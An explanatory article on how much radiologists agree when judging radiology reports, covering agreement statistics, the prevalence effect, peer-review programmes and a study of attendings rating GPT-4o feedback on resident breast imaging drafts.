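# Agreement among radiologists who judge radiology reports, and what it means for expert ground truth

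## What radiologists rate in a report and how agreement is measured

A radiology report is a radiologist's written account of a medical image, such as a chest X-ray or CT scan, for the doctor who ordered the exam. Its two main parts are the findings, which describe what the radiologist saw, and the impression, which is a short conclusion drawn from the findings. That doctor often reads the impression first.

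In a teaching hospital, two people commonly share the writing of a radiology report. A resident, who is still training in the specialty, looks at the images and dictates a draft. An attending, a fully qualified specialist (called a consultant in British and Norwegian hospitals), also looks at the images, edits the draft as needed and signs the final version. The signed report guides the patient's treatment. Years later, it may also be included in a research dataset as the reference report, which is the text that researchers take as correct for that image.

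AI systems now write radiology reports too. To score these systems, researchers usually ask radiologists to judge the reports and treat their judgments as the ground truth, or gold standard. But radiologists who judge the same report often disagree about its errors and how much they matter. A system's score therefore depends partly on who judged its reports. Noise in the ratings also limits how closely any automatic metric can match them, and this limit is called the reliability ceiling.

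Inter-rater reliability is the usual term for how much the raters of a report, whether people or models, agree in their judgments of the same items. Reported values vary widely, even for the same two people in the same study. Much of that variation comes from the rating task and the choice of statistic.

### Four tasks under one name

A radiologist who checks a report against the image has to read the image again. This is the most demanding way to rate a report and the closest to clinical work. Two raters can disagree about whether a shadow is a nodule or a vessel before they consider the report's wording, so their disagreement about the report includes the ordinary disagreement among radiologists about images.

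Comparing a candidate report with a reference report is quicker, since the rater only needs to read two texts. In *RadJEPA* (Khan, Husain and colleagues, 2026), two clinical annotators graded 500 AI-written chest X-ray reports against references, from 5 for a report clinically equivalent to the reference down to 0 for one that was unsafe or dangerously contradicted it. The weakness of this method is its reliance on the reference, which can omit findings. *TransXplainRRG* (Mondal, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written report that mentioned a pacemaker that was visible on the X-ray but missing from the original report. A rater with the image would give the system credit for the pacemaker, while a rater with only the reference would have to mark it as an invention.

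A rater can also look for errors in the text alone, without the image or a reference. For example, the findings may describe a fracture of the left wrist and the impression a fracture of the right, or the dictation software may have inserted a word that makes no sense. These errors are comparatively clear, but a consistent report can still describe the wrong disease.

Judgments of style or usefulness, such as whether a report is too long or hedges too much to be helpful, are harder to settle. Departments and individual radiologists have a house style, meaning habits about what to mention, how to word it and how much to write. A rater with different habits may mark a report down without thinking anything in it is false, and looking at the image will not resolve that disagreement.

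Studies do not always separate these tasks. Mondal and colleagues used language models to rearrange AI-written reports into a fixed order, starting with devices, then heart, then lungs, and graded the results from 0 to 4. A 1 meant that the order had changed, a 3 that a finding was missing, and a 4 that a critical abnormality was missing, so the same scale covered both presentation and patient safety. Questions about clinically significant errors also combine two judgments, because the rater has to notice an error and then decide whether it could change the patient's care. Two raters can differ on either judgment, and a single agreement figure does not show which.

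### Two raters and the correction for chance

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters gave the same label. It is easy to understand. But in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) point out that it doesn't account for agreement by chance, and that it treats a small disagreement on a five-point scale the same as one between the two ends.

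Luck can do a lot. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, give the example of two tossed coins, which match about half the time although nothing connects them. Cohen's kappa takes this kind of matching out:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each rater kept their own overall rate of each label but assigned labels independently of the other rater. With two labels, p_e is the product of the raters' "accept" rates plus the product of their "reject" rates. The denominator is the most by which agreement could exceed chance, and kappa is the fraction of that amount the raters achieved. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and negative values mean less agreement than expected by chance.

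On an ordered scale researchers often prefer weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement according to its size. With the common quadratic weights, a gap of two grades costs four times as much as a gap of one:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

The choice between the two versions affects the measured agreement. In the RadJEPA study, the two annotators reached a weighted kappa of 0.91 on the scale from 0 to 5. Khan and colleagues also recorded whether each report was acceptable, defined as a score of 4 or more, and the ordinary kappa for that judgment was 0.83. Both values come from the same ratings, but a 3 against a 4 is a small disagreement on the full scale and a total one after the cut at 4.

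Cohen's kappa works only for two raters. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more, but it requires the same number of ratings for every report and ignores any order among the labels.

### More raters, missing ratings and numerical scores

Krippendorff's alpha counts disagreement instead of agreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were assigned to the reports at random. The measure of disagreement depends on the scale, and *K-Alpha Calculator–Krippendorff's Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) lists the options. For unordered labels, the distance between two ratings is 0 if they match and 1 if they do not. For numerical scores, it is the squared difference. For ordered grades, it depends on how many ratings lie between the two grades, so a step across a part of the scale with many ratings counts for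 more than a step across a part with few.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and allows missing ratings, which is useful when each radiologist has time for only some of the reports. The calculation leaves out any report with only one rating. When the labels are unordered and no ratings are missing, alpha is close to Fleiss' kappa. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* attributes the remaining difference to how the two define expected agreement.

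The intraclass correlation, or ICC, starts from the spread of the scores. Scores differ because some reports are better than others, because some raters are stricter than others, and because of leftover noise. The ICC is the part of the spread that belongs to the reports:

ICC = variance between reports / (variance between reports + variance between raters + leftover variance)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures reliability, which *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* (Quinn, Tryposkiadis and colleagues, 2023) defines as how well the measurements distinguish between cases. The ICC is therefore low when the reports are all very similar, however careful the raters are.

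Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms of the ICC and say that researchers must report which one they used. The forms differ in whether the same raters scored everything and whether those raters represent a wider population. They also differ in whether a rater who is always one point stricter counts as disagreeing. The formula above counts this as disagreement, but a "consistency" ICC does not, because it leaves out the variance between raters.

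The largest difference between types of ICC is often between the reliability of a single rater and the reliability of several raters' average. If a single rater's ICC is 0.50, the average of four such raters has an ICC of 0.80, from the same data. Readers need to know which of the two a study reports to interpret the number. Quinn and colleagues reviewed 79 imaging studies and found that 41 reported an ICC, but only 19 of those stated the type.

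### Rankings and error counts

Raters sometimes rank reports by quality, or count the errors in each report, which implies a ranking. Kendall's W measures how closely several raters' rankings agree, using the sum of the ranks each report received. The more the raters agree, the further apart these sums are, and W is their spread divided by the largest spread possible. W runs from 0 to 1 and is not corrected for chance. When m raters rank at random, W averages 1/m, so with two raters a W of 0.5 is what random ranking would give on average.

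Kendall's tau-b compares two rankings, either from two raters or from a rater and an automatic metric. It looks at every pair of reports:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((N − T_1)(N − T_2))

N is the number of pairs, C the number that both rankings put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders. T_1 and T_2 are the numbers of pairs tied in the first and second rankings. Ties matter here because many reports have no errors or just one. A tau-b of 1 means the two rankings have the same order throughout, 0 means no tendency toward the same or opposite order, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other.

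Both statistics measure how similarly raters order the items, which is a weaker condition than agreement. Geijer and colleagues warn that a correlation can be close to 1 even when two raters seldom give the same score, and they advise against using correlation in place of an agreement measure.

### Why the values cannot be ranked against each other

One radiologist might count 0, 1, 2 and 3 errors in four reports, while a stricter colleague counts 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each agreement statistic measures something different about these counts.

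| Statistic | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Identical judgments | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | Identical judgments, corrected for chance | −0.14 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (numerical scores) | Closeness of scores, against a random dealing-out of all the scores | 0.22 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | Closeness of scores, against chance at each rater's own rates | 0.38 |
| ICC (one rater, strictness counts) | Share of the spread that belongs to the reports | 0.45 |
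| ICC (one rater, strictness ignored) | The same share after removing constant differences between raters | 1.00 |
| Kendall's W | Shared order among raters | 1.00 |
| Kendall's tau-b | Pairs of reports in the same order | 1.00 |

All eight values are correct. Whether these two radiologists agree depends on what the ratings are for. If one always finds two more errors than the other, their ratings can still show which of two AI systems makes fewer errors, but the ratings don't match closely enough to publish the number of errors per report.

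A tau-b of 0.6 in one study therefore doesn't show worse agreement than an ICC of 0.7 in another. Agreement values can differ even within one dataset. For the scores from 0 to 5 in the RadJEPA study, the two human annotators and three language models together had an alpha of 0.77 and an ICC of 0.80, while the two humans alone had a weighted kappa of 0.91. Kappa also depends so heavily on the mix of cases that Geijer and colleagues think kappa values can be compared between studies only in broad terms.

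Verbal labels for kappa values hide all this. The most popular set comes from the statisticians Landis and Koch. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* lists their labels as "poor" for kappa below 0, "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80, and "almost perfect" above that. Quinn and colleagues note that Landis and Koch described these cut-offs as an arbitrary benchmark for the example in their paper. *Inter-Rater Reliability of Collateral Status Assessment Based on CT Angiography* sets out a scheme from the statistician Fleiss that has only three bands, with everything under 0.4 "poor" and everything from 0.75 "excellent", so a kappa of 0.30 is "fair" under Landis and Koch's scheme but "poor" under Fleiss's.

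Krippendorff's own advice for alpha is stricter than either. Marzi and colleagues give his thresholds as 0.80 for a reliable rating and 0.67 for tentative conclusions. Khan and colleagues describe the alpha of 0.77 in the RadJEPA study as "substantial", which matches the Landis and Koch scale, but by Krippendorff's thresholds it supports only tentative conclusions. The labels are conventions and don't measure how much a disagreement would harm a patient.

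They also seem to have little effect on researchers' conclusions. In the review by Quinn and colleagues, kappa ranged from −0.05 to 1.00 among imaging studies with favourable conclusions about a test or its variability.

### The prevalence effect

The mix of cases deserves a closer look, because AI-written reports often produce a lopsided one. Suppose two radiologists each decide whether to accept 100 reports. They both accept 85, both reject 3, and split on the other 12, six in each direction. They agree on 88 reports, so p_o is 0.88. Each of them accepted 91 reports and rejected 9. At those rates chance alone would have both accept 0.91 × 0.91 = 82.8% of the reports and both reject 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.8%, which makes p_e about 0.836. So:

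κ = (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.27

Now give them a batch with far more bad reports in it. They both accept 44, both reject 44, and again split on 12, six in each direction. Agreement is still 88%. But each radiologist now accepts half the reports, p_e falls to 0.50, and:

κ = (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.76

The radiologists differ exactly as often as before, but kappa has nearly tripled. This is the prevalence effect, in which chance-corrected agreement falls when nearly all items get the same rating, even if the raters seldom differ. Krippendorff's alpha has the same problem, giving 0.27 and 0.76 for the same two batches. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes the combination of high agreement and low kappa as a paradox that affects all kappa-like measures.

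The low kappa partly reflects real disagreement. In the lopsided batch, the radiologists rejected 15 reports between them but agreed on only 3 of those rejections. That is poor performance if the purpose is to catch bad reports, and the 88% agreement obscures it. Kappa cannot separate this disagreement from the effect of having few bad reports to agree about.

Kowalska and colleagues recommend measuring agreement on each label separately. Agreement on rejection is twice the number of joint rejections, divided by that doubled number plus the number of splits, which gives 6 / (6 + 12), or 33%. For acceptance it is 170 / (170 + 12), or 93%. In the balanced batch both figures are 88%.

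The same pattern appears in Kowalska and colleagues' own data, which come from outside radiology. Two veterinary examiners judged the left eyes of 60 dogs as fit or unfit for breeding. They agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, yet kappa was only 0.18, because 52 of those 53 were joint verdicts of "fit". Agreement on "unfit" was 22%. When Kowalska and colleagues artificially rebalanced the table, leaving the seven disagreements unchanged, kappa rose to 0.77. The original kappa depended on a handful of rare cases and was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.38.

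Statisticians have proposed corrections to kappa. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa is 2p_o − 1, which gives 0.76 for both batches of reports above. It ignores the mix of reports, so it is just percent agreement on a different scale. Gwet's AC1, which defines chance agreement differently, gives 0.86 for the lopsided batch and 0.76 for the balanced one, whereas kappa is higher for the balanced batch. Geijer and colleagues add that the Landis and Koch labels are inappropriate for AC1. Both statistics are more useful alongside kappa than as replacements for it.

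The TransXplainRRG study shows the full range of the effect. Two radiologists independently rated material from the same 100 chest X-ray cases. They classified the risk that errors in the AI-written reports posed to the patient as immediate, long-term, both or none. They also graded versions that a language model had put in anatomical order, and versions that it had cut down to the abnormal findings. For the shortened versions, they recorded the degree of error and whether the text was safe. The last column of the table gives the chance agreement implied by the reported agreement and kappa.

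| What the two radiologists rated | Agreement | Kappa | Weighted kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk category of the full report | 55% | 0.303 | 0.446 | 35% |
| Reordered report | 92% | 0.468 | 0.713 | 85% |
| Abnormal findings only: degree of error | 79% | 0.095 | 0.054 | 77% |
| Abnormal findings only: safety | 100% | undefined | none | 100% |

The radiologists' percent agreement was much higher for degree of error than for risk category, but their kappa was much lower. Mondal and colleagues attribute the low kappa to imbalance, since most of the shortened reports had no error. The arithmetic supports this explanation, because the observed agreement of 79% was barely above the 77% expected by chance. The 79% is therefore not evidence that the two radiologists can recognise a faulty summary, though the low kappa doesn't show that they can't. The weighted kappa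 is lower still, so their disagreements on the error scale were not all small.

The safety row is an extreme case: both radiologists gave every report the same label, so observed and chance agreement are both 1 and the formula becomes 0/0. Their perfect agreement doesn't show whether they would agree about an unsafe report, because neither thought any of these reports was unsafe.

The disagreement over risk categories is the most worrying, despite the higher kappa. The radiologists put 45 of 100 reports into different categories, which is a lot where patient safety is concerned, even without correcting for chance. The weighted kappa of 0.446 suggests better agreement, but it assumes that the categories form a scale, and it is not obvious where a long-term risk belongs between an immediate risk and no risk.

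Quinn and colleagues recommend that studies report kappa together with percent agreement and, if possible, the raw table of who gave which label. For the lopsided batch of 100 reports, that table has four entries: 85, 6, 6 and 3. A reader can use them to calculate every two-label statistic in this section, and can also see that only three reports were rated bad by both radiologists.

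## Radiologists reviewing colleagues' reports before generative AI

Radiologists disagreed about images and reports long before AI systems wrote reports. *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans* (Guérin, Jamali and colleagues, 2015) traces the research back to 1959, when L. H. Garland claimed that radiologists missed about 30% of tuberculosis cases in chest X-ray screening. It also cites a later study in which three experienced observers read emergency X-rays independently. All three agreed on 74% of the skeletal X-rays, 61% of the chest X-rays and 51% of the abdominal ones.

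Reference reports come out of this same routine work, so the older studies give some idea of how far to trust them.

### One patient, ten reports

In *Variability in diagnostic error rates of 10 MRI centers* (2017), Herzog, Elgort and colleagues followed a 63-year-old woman with low back pain and nerve symptoms on her right side. She had an MRI of her lower spine at ten centres within three weeks, and each centre reported its own scan.

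The ten reports named 49 distinct findings, each a particular abnormality at a particular level of the spine. None appeared in all ten reports, one appeared in nine, and 16 appeared in only one. Fleiss' kappa across all the findings was 0.20.

To count errors, two spine radiologists from the research team separately read reference scans made just before and just after the ten scans, then agreed on a list of 25 findings. On average, a centre's report missed 10.9 of those findings and included 1.6 findings not on the list.

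If a research dataset had used one of the ten reports as its reference, and an AI system had listed exactly the 25 findings, about 11 of them would, on average, count as invented. The system would also be penalized for omitting one or two findings that the specialists had rejected.

These numbers call for caution because the study covered only one patient and the centres used their own scanners, so some of the variation may come from the images. Nearly nine-tenths of the errors were omissions, some of which may reflect reporting style rather than missed diagnoses. A radiologist who leaves out a slightly bulging disc in a 63-year-old may have seen it and judged it not worth reporting. The kappa also covers only findings that at least one report mentioned, so it doesn't count the centres' agreement on what was normal. The funder also had an interest in the subject. Spreemo Health's Quality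 Research Institute paid for the study, and Herzog was the institute's executive director, according to Becker's Spine's *HSS study underscores consequence of diagnostic errors for lumbar spine conditions*.

Still, none of this easily explains why no finding appeared in all ten centres' reports. Herzog and colleagues chose a common complaint and a common scan rather than a difficult case.

### Disagreeing with oneself

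Radiologists disagree with each other partly because they are inconsistent in their own readings. In *Abdominal and pelvic computed tomography (CT) interpretation*, Abujudeh, Boland and colleagues (2010) had experienced radiologists re-read abdominal scans that either they or a colleague had reported. The new readings sometimes differed from the radiologists' own reports as well as from their colleagues'.

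*Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists* gives a breakdown for lung CT. Four radiologists each read the same 65 scans twice. The most consistent of them gave a different verdict the second time on 11 scans, or 17%, and the least consistent on 21, or 32%. Kappa between a radiologist's own two readings ran from 0.48 to 0.83, and kappa between different radiologists from 0.36 to 0.73. (These kappas are higher than a plain split into normal and abnormal would give for those counts, so they probably rest on a finer grading. The raw counts are easier to interpret.)

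The radiologists mostly agreed with themselves more than with each other, but the two ranges of agreement overlap considerably. If every rater scores each report only once, there is no way to separate a rater's own inconsistency from disagreement between raters. A score that the same rater would have changed a month later is counted as disagreement with colleagues.

A reference report is therefore one radiologist's opinion on one day, sometimes based on a resident's draft, and it can be wrong.

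### RADPEER, a scale for scoring colleagues

Hospitals wanted to measure such disagreements to check the quality of their radiologists' work. In North America, they usually use RADPEER, a peer review programme run by the American College of Radiology (ACR). More than 10,000 radiologists, about a third of all radiologists in the United States, had taken part by the time of O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski's (2013) pilot study, *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*.

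Radiologists who read a new scan often compare it with the patient's previous scan and its report. In RADPEER, they also score that old report. On the version of the scale that O'Keeffe and colleagues used, a 1 means agreement. Scores of 2 to 4 mean that the first radiologist missed a diagnosis, with 2 for one that radiologists would not usually make, 3 for one they should usually make, and 4 for one they should almost always make. There was also a 0 for praise, which the reviewers in the pilot gave three times in 1,705 cases.

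The scores measure how excusable a miss was, not how much it could harm the patient. ACR's *Radpeer Data Dictionary* describes a version that adds a letter for clinical significance. A 2a is an understandable miss that is unlikely to be significant, and a 2b is an understandable miss that is likely to be. Scores of 3a and 3b make the same distinction for diagnoses that radiologists should make most of the time. This version has no score of 4. O'Keeffe and colleagues say that few reviewers rated significance, which was optional, because they rarely had enough clinical information to judge it.

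Bender, Linnau and colleagues (2012), in *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, tested whether different reviewers would give the same discrepancy the same score. They took 25 cases from their department's quality database in which radiologists had already recorded a discrepancy. They removed the original reports and the radiologists' names, and gave 21 subspecialist attendings the images, the reason for each exam and a description of the discrepancy. Because the discrepancy was described to them, the attendings only had to judge how serious it was.

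Kappa was 0.11 on the full scale (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.16). When Bender and colleagues grouped the scores by whether they lead to further review, as scores of 3 and 4 do, kappa rose only to 0.20. In 20 of the 25 cases, the raters did not even agree that there was a discrepancy.

That last figure exaggerates the disagreement, since a single dissenter among 21 raters is enough to count. Kappa may also be low partly because every case was a known discrepancy, so the cases varied little. But a kappa of 0.20 on whether a case needs further review is poor for a tool used to judge people's work. The attendings' expertise did not significantly improve agreement in subgroup analyses by subspecialty.

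*Second-Opinion Subspecialty Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology* is a counterexample. Specialist consultants compared their own readings with outside reports on 2,326 exams and found clinically important differences in 26.2%. They agreed closely with each other on the size of the discrepancies, with a kappa of 0.93. This is probably because of the mix of cases. Most of the exams had no important difference, and it's easier to tell a serious discrepancy from none than to grade 25 discrepancies against each other. It may also have helped that the consultants shared a subspecialty and perhaps one department's habits.

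The same study shows that a specialist's second opinion can also be wrong. Among the 407 cases with a large discrepancy in which pathology later established the diagnosis, the second opinion was correct in 334 (82%).

The prevalence effect also lowers kappa in audits of this kind. In *Inter-observer agreement in audit of quality of radiology requests and reports* (2004), observers scored the quality of 296 request forms and 150 reports and rated most items acceptable. Only 14 of 90 kappa values exceeded 0.60. On items such as the appropriateness of the request, mean agreement ranged from 67% to 76% and kappa from 0.08 to 0.24.

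### Why routine review finds so few disagreements

RADPEER reviews show much less disagreement between radiologists than blinded research studies, in which the second radiologist doesn't know what the first one wrote. In the RADPEER pilot by O'Keeffe and colleagues, ten reviewers at an outpatient practice in Alberta agreed with the old report in 99.1% of cases. They recorded 12 discrepancies in 1,705 cases, ten of them scored 3 or 4. Other RADPEER studies found overall discrepancy rates of 2.9% to 4.4%. Blinded studies have reported disagreement of 30% or more.

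One reason is that radiologists are reluctant to criticise colleagues. O'Keeffe and colleagues cite a study in which some reviewers gave a score of 1 but wrote minor criticisms that should have earned a 2. The threshold for giving a 2 also varies between radiologists. Within one institution, individual radiologists gave that score at rates from 0% to 7.3%.

Outside reviewers have less reason than colleagues to be polite. In *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (2013), a panel of experienced academic radiologists reviewed more than 12,600 readings by 42 radiologists at five practices. The panel found significant errors in 3.5%, more than any of the in-house programmes that O'Keeffe and colleagues compared. The practices and the scale also differed, so politeness may not explain the whole gap. Brady (2016), in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, gives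 a similar estimate of 3–5% for everyday work and says that many targeted studies report much higher rates.

The share of normal scans also affects how often radiologists disagree. Ten of the 12 discrepancies in the Alberta pilot were findings that the first radiologist had missed, and there is little to miss on a normal scan. Suppose that two radiologists disagree on 20% of abnormal scans and never on normal ones. They will disagree on 2% of all scans in a clinic where 10% are abnormal, and on 12% in a research sample where 60% are abnormal, even though they read equally well in both. The pilot's reviewers recorded no discrepancies in 385 mammograms, and O'Keeffe and colleagues suggest that this may be because most mammograms are screening exams without significant abnormalities.

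Research protocols also record more findings than clinical reports do, since a researcher may ask every reader about a fixed list. Two readers who must each tick a box for every disc in the spine have many more chances to disagree than two who write "mild degenerative change".

Reviewers also skip cases, and probably not at random. The Alberta reviewers left 24% of their assigned cases unscored, and one left 74%. O'Keeffe and colleagues think RADPEER reviewers in general are likely to skip the most complex cases when time is short.

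A RADPEER reviewer sees the first report, which is probably the most important difference. Guérin and colleagues removed the first report's influence while keeping the radiologists in their normal work. At a Montreal hospital, they put 119 outpatient head CT scans back into the next day's worklist as if they were new, and the second reader never saw the first report. Eight neuroradiologists knew that a study was under way but could not tell which scans belonged to it.

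The pairs of reports agreed well on whether there was any clinically pertinent finding, with a kappa of 0.86, but they matched in content for only 75.6% of patients. In 9.2%, both reports mentioned the finding but differed on its location or severity. In the other 15.1%, one report left out a finding or contradicted the other. Many of these patients had a known disease, and the radiologists disagreed about whether it had changed. For example, one reported that a brain tumour had come back and the other that it had not. Both reports in such a pair may count as abnormal, so kappa can be high even when some reports seriously contradict each other.

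Guérin and colleagues had expected discrepancies in about 5% of cases. They attribute the difference between this and the observed rate mainly to blinding, and cite a meta-analysis of CT studies in which the rate of major discrepancies was 2.0% when the second radiologist knew the first report and 12.1% when they did not. The confidence interval for the second figure is wide (4.4% to 29.4%), but it doesn't overlap with the interval for the first. A radiologist checking an existing report, whether a person or software wrote it, is therefore likely to agree with it more often than two radiologists reading independently would agree with each other.

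Guérin and colleagues' sample was small and had a high proportion of abnormal scans, and most of the discrepancies made no difference to the patient's care. Comparing the reports also required judgment. One author classified every pair of reports, and a senior colleague who could see the classifications then checked them. The team considered adding a second, blinded judge but decided against it because the two judges might have disagreed, "at the risk of launching an infinite regress", a problem that every study using radiologists to judge reports faces at some stage.

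Many departments have since replaced scoring with peer learning, in which colleagues discuss instructive cases instead of grading each other's errors. Most radiologists have made this change, according to Health Imaging's *Most radiologists have moved toward peer learning, but many want more standardization*.

### What "probably" means

Two radiologists can also draw the same conclusion from the same finding and still write different reports, because they have no standard wording for uncertainty. One large academic hospital surveyed its 239 radiologists, and 142 replied. They chose the phrase they preferred for each of six levels of diagnostic certainty from a list of 16 common phrases.

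| Level of certainty | Most popular phrase | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% confident | "consistent with" | 45.1% |
| Very high likelihood | "highly suggestive of" | 46.5% |
| High likelihood | "most likely" | 31.0% |
| Intermediate likelihood | "may represent" | 50.7% |
| Low likelihood | "unlikely" | 47.2% |
| Very low likelihood | "very unlikely" | 40.1% |

Only "may represent" won a majority, and barely. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.217, far below even his lower threshold of 0.67.

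This measures which words radiologists choose, though, and they might still understand each other's words. In *Are We Speaking the Same Language?*, Grant, O'Reilly and colleagues (2021) asked radiologists and emergency physicians at one institution what probability each of 18 phrases conveyed, from under 10% to over 90%. The two groups differed significantly on only one phrase, "compatible with", which meant a higher probability to the radiologists.

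That is more encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Only 32 radiologists and 42 emergency physicians answered, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences. It also compared departments, which can have the same spread of answers even when the people within each one disagree. Grant and colleagues found that "diagnostic of" was more specific than other phrases for probabilities over 90%, as was "most likely" for those around 75%. No phrase stood out for probabilities of 50% or below.

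Slides on the ACR website describe an older survey in which radiologists and referring doctors agreed poorly when they ranked 12 terms for diagnostic certainty, though the slides note that so many terms are hard to rank consistently. One remedy is a fixed scale, such as the one Panicek and Hricak developed in 2009 and describe in *How sure are you, doctor?*. They printed it in every report so that readers could look up each term. In the slides' version, "consistent with" means over 90%, "probable" about 75%, "possible" about 50%, "less likely" about 25% and "unlikely" under 10%.

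"Cannot exclude" is not on that scale, and it's hard to place because it literally fits any probability above zero. One radiologist may use it to express suspicion and another as a routine precaution. A rater who compares "pneumonia cannot be excluded" with "probable pneumonia" has to guess what the first report's author meant before deciding whether the two reports disagree.

A fixed scale makes radiologists' wording uniform but not necessarily accurate. Testing accuracy requires checking how often the disease was present when a radiologist wrote "probable". MIT's *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists’ diagnostic reports* describes early work that does this for chest X-rays, comparing radiologists' phrases with outcomes and suggesting better-calibrated ones. The researchers do not yet know whether radiologists will accept the suggestions or, if they do, whether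 they can adjust their habits.

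## Attending and resident radiologists comparing drafts with final reports

Comparing a resident's draft with the final report shows what the attending thought worth changing. In *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* (2020), Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues tracked these changes in 78,625 reports at University Hospital Basel. They counted an average of 4.1 changed words per report, and the words that changed most often were "right", "left", "one" and "none". Changing "left kidney" to "right kidney" is clearly a correction, but many other edits could be either corrections or matters of the attending's taste, and counting changed words doesn't distinguish between them.

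Verdone, Cardall and colleagues at New York University asked eight radiologists to make that judgment in *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025). They wanted to know whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could give residents useful feedback on their breast imaging drafts, and needed human answers for comparison. Four of the radiologists were attendings with 2, 4, 5 and 15 years of experience since their breast imaging fellowships. The other four were residents, three in their first year and one in the second.

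Each rater independently judged the same 100 pairs of a draft and a final report, without seeing the images. The screen showed the attending's additions in green and deletions in red. Verdone and colleagues had excluded nearly identical pairs, so the raters had more to disagree about than they would in a random day's reports.

### Three questions about each pair

The raters answered three yes-or-no questions, two of which depend on BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary and scoring system for breast imaging. Its categories include 1 for a negative exam, 2 for a benign finding, 3 for a probably benign one, and 4 and 5 for findings that call for a biopsy.

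The question about findings was whether one version mentioned an important finding that the other lacked. The question about descriptions was whether the draft omitted or misused BI-RADS terms for a finding in both versions. The question about diagnoses was whether the draft's BI-RADS category fitted its own description.

The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each question, with 95% confidence intervals.

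| Question | All eight raters | Four attendings | Four residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 0.767 (0.679–0.842) | 0.813 (0.717–0.895) | 0.723 (0.612–0.819) |
| Descriptions | 0.595 (0.506–0.680) | 0.646 (0.534–0.746) | 0.586 (0.471–0.690) |
| Diagnoses | 0.567 (0.395–0.695) | 0.648 (0.451–0.793) | 0.518 (0.317–0.664) |

Only the attendings' agreement on findings passes Krippendorff's threshold of 0.80. On descriptions and diagnoses, neither group reaches even his lower one of 0.67.

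The attendings agreed more among themselves than the residents did on all three questions. But the two groups' intervals overlap on each question, and Verdone and colleagues report no test of the difference. The three results also aren't independent, because they come from the same eight people, and one careless or unusually strict resident could lower the residents' agreement on every question.

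The low alpha for diagnoses is partly a prevalence effect. The attendings answered "yes" to that question only 15% of the time, against 33.5% for findings and 38.75% for descriptions. The paper labels these as consensus rates, but they appear to be percentages of the attendings' 400 individual answers to each question. Verdone and colleagues also report how many pairs split the attendings two against two. Combined with the alphas, these figures allow a rough estimate of how often all four attendings agreed, and how often a second attending would repeat a colleague's "yes".

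| Question | Two–two splits | Unanimous pairs (implied) | Chance that a second attending repeats a "yes" (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 5 | 85 | 88% |
| Descriptions | 8 | 69 | 78% |
| Diagnoses | 6 | 84 | 70% |

The attendings were unanimous about diagnoses almost as often as about findings, although alpha is far lower for diagnoses. The low alpha is still meaningful, because if one attending flagged a draft's diagnosis as inconsistent, a given colleague would disagree nearly a third of the time. That matters if the flag is meant to teach a resident something.

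On descriptions, however, the attendings did disagree more often, with at least one dissenting on about 31 of the 100 pairs.

### A clinical matter or a matter of style

Verdone and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement about descriptions to deciding whether a changed descriptor was clinically significant or merely stylistic. The 18 teaching attendings in their breast imaging section write reports differently. Some give the size and location of every cyst, while others write "benign cysts in both breasts". Some mention biopsy clips and benign calcifications, and others report only what is new or significant. Verdone and colleagues consider the importance of such a difference subjective if it changes neither the BI-RADS category nor the recommendation.

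If a resident writes "benign cysts in both breasts", one attending may add a page of measurements and another may change nothing. A rater who sees the added measurements has to decide whether the draft was deficient or the attending just prefers more detail.

The explanation is plausible, but the raters' written comments support it only weakly. Verdone and colleagues categorized the comments that directly addressed GPT-4o's answers. Raters complained that the model was too strict about style in about 10% of these comments and that it had raised something clinically irrelevant in 4%. In 64%, they explained why the model's answer was wrong. The comments also concern disagreements between a rater and the model, which may have different causes from disagreements between two radiologists.

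In one case, the draft described a possible abnormality as "less conspicuous" on additional mammogram views. The attending's version said it "effaces", meaning it disappears, and concluded that it was overlapping normal tissue. GPT-4o flagged the difference, but an attending rater did not, reasoning that the terms are often interchangeable. However, the BI-RADS criteria in GPT-4o's instructions put a focal asymmetry that only partly effaces in category 3, which calls for follow-up within months, so a stricter rater could reasonably have flagged the difference too.

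Another draft described a complicated cyst and put it in category 2. GPT-4o flagged this because its instructions listed an isolated complicated cyst under category 3. The attending rater replied that a complicated cyst is a benign finding and that the draft was consistent. They disagreed because they applied different rules, not because either had misread the report.

Some disagreements were simply mistakes by the raters, even though the edits were highlighted in colour. After seeing the model's explanation, one rater wrote "I missed that !" and another admitted to misreading. Mistakes like these affect any agreement figure.

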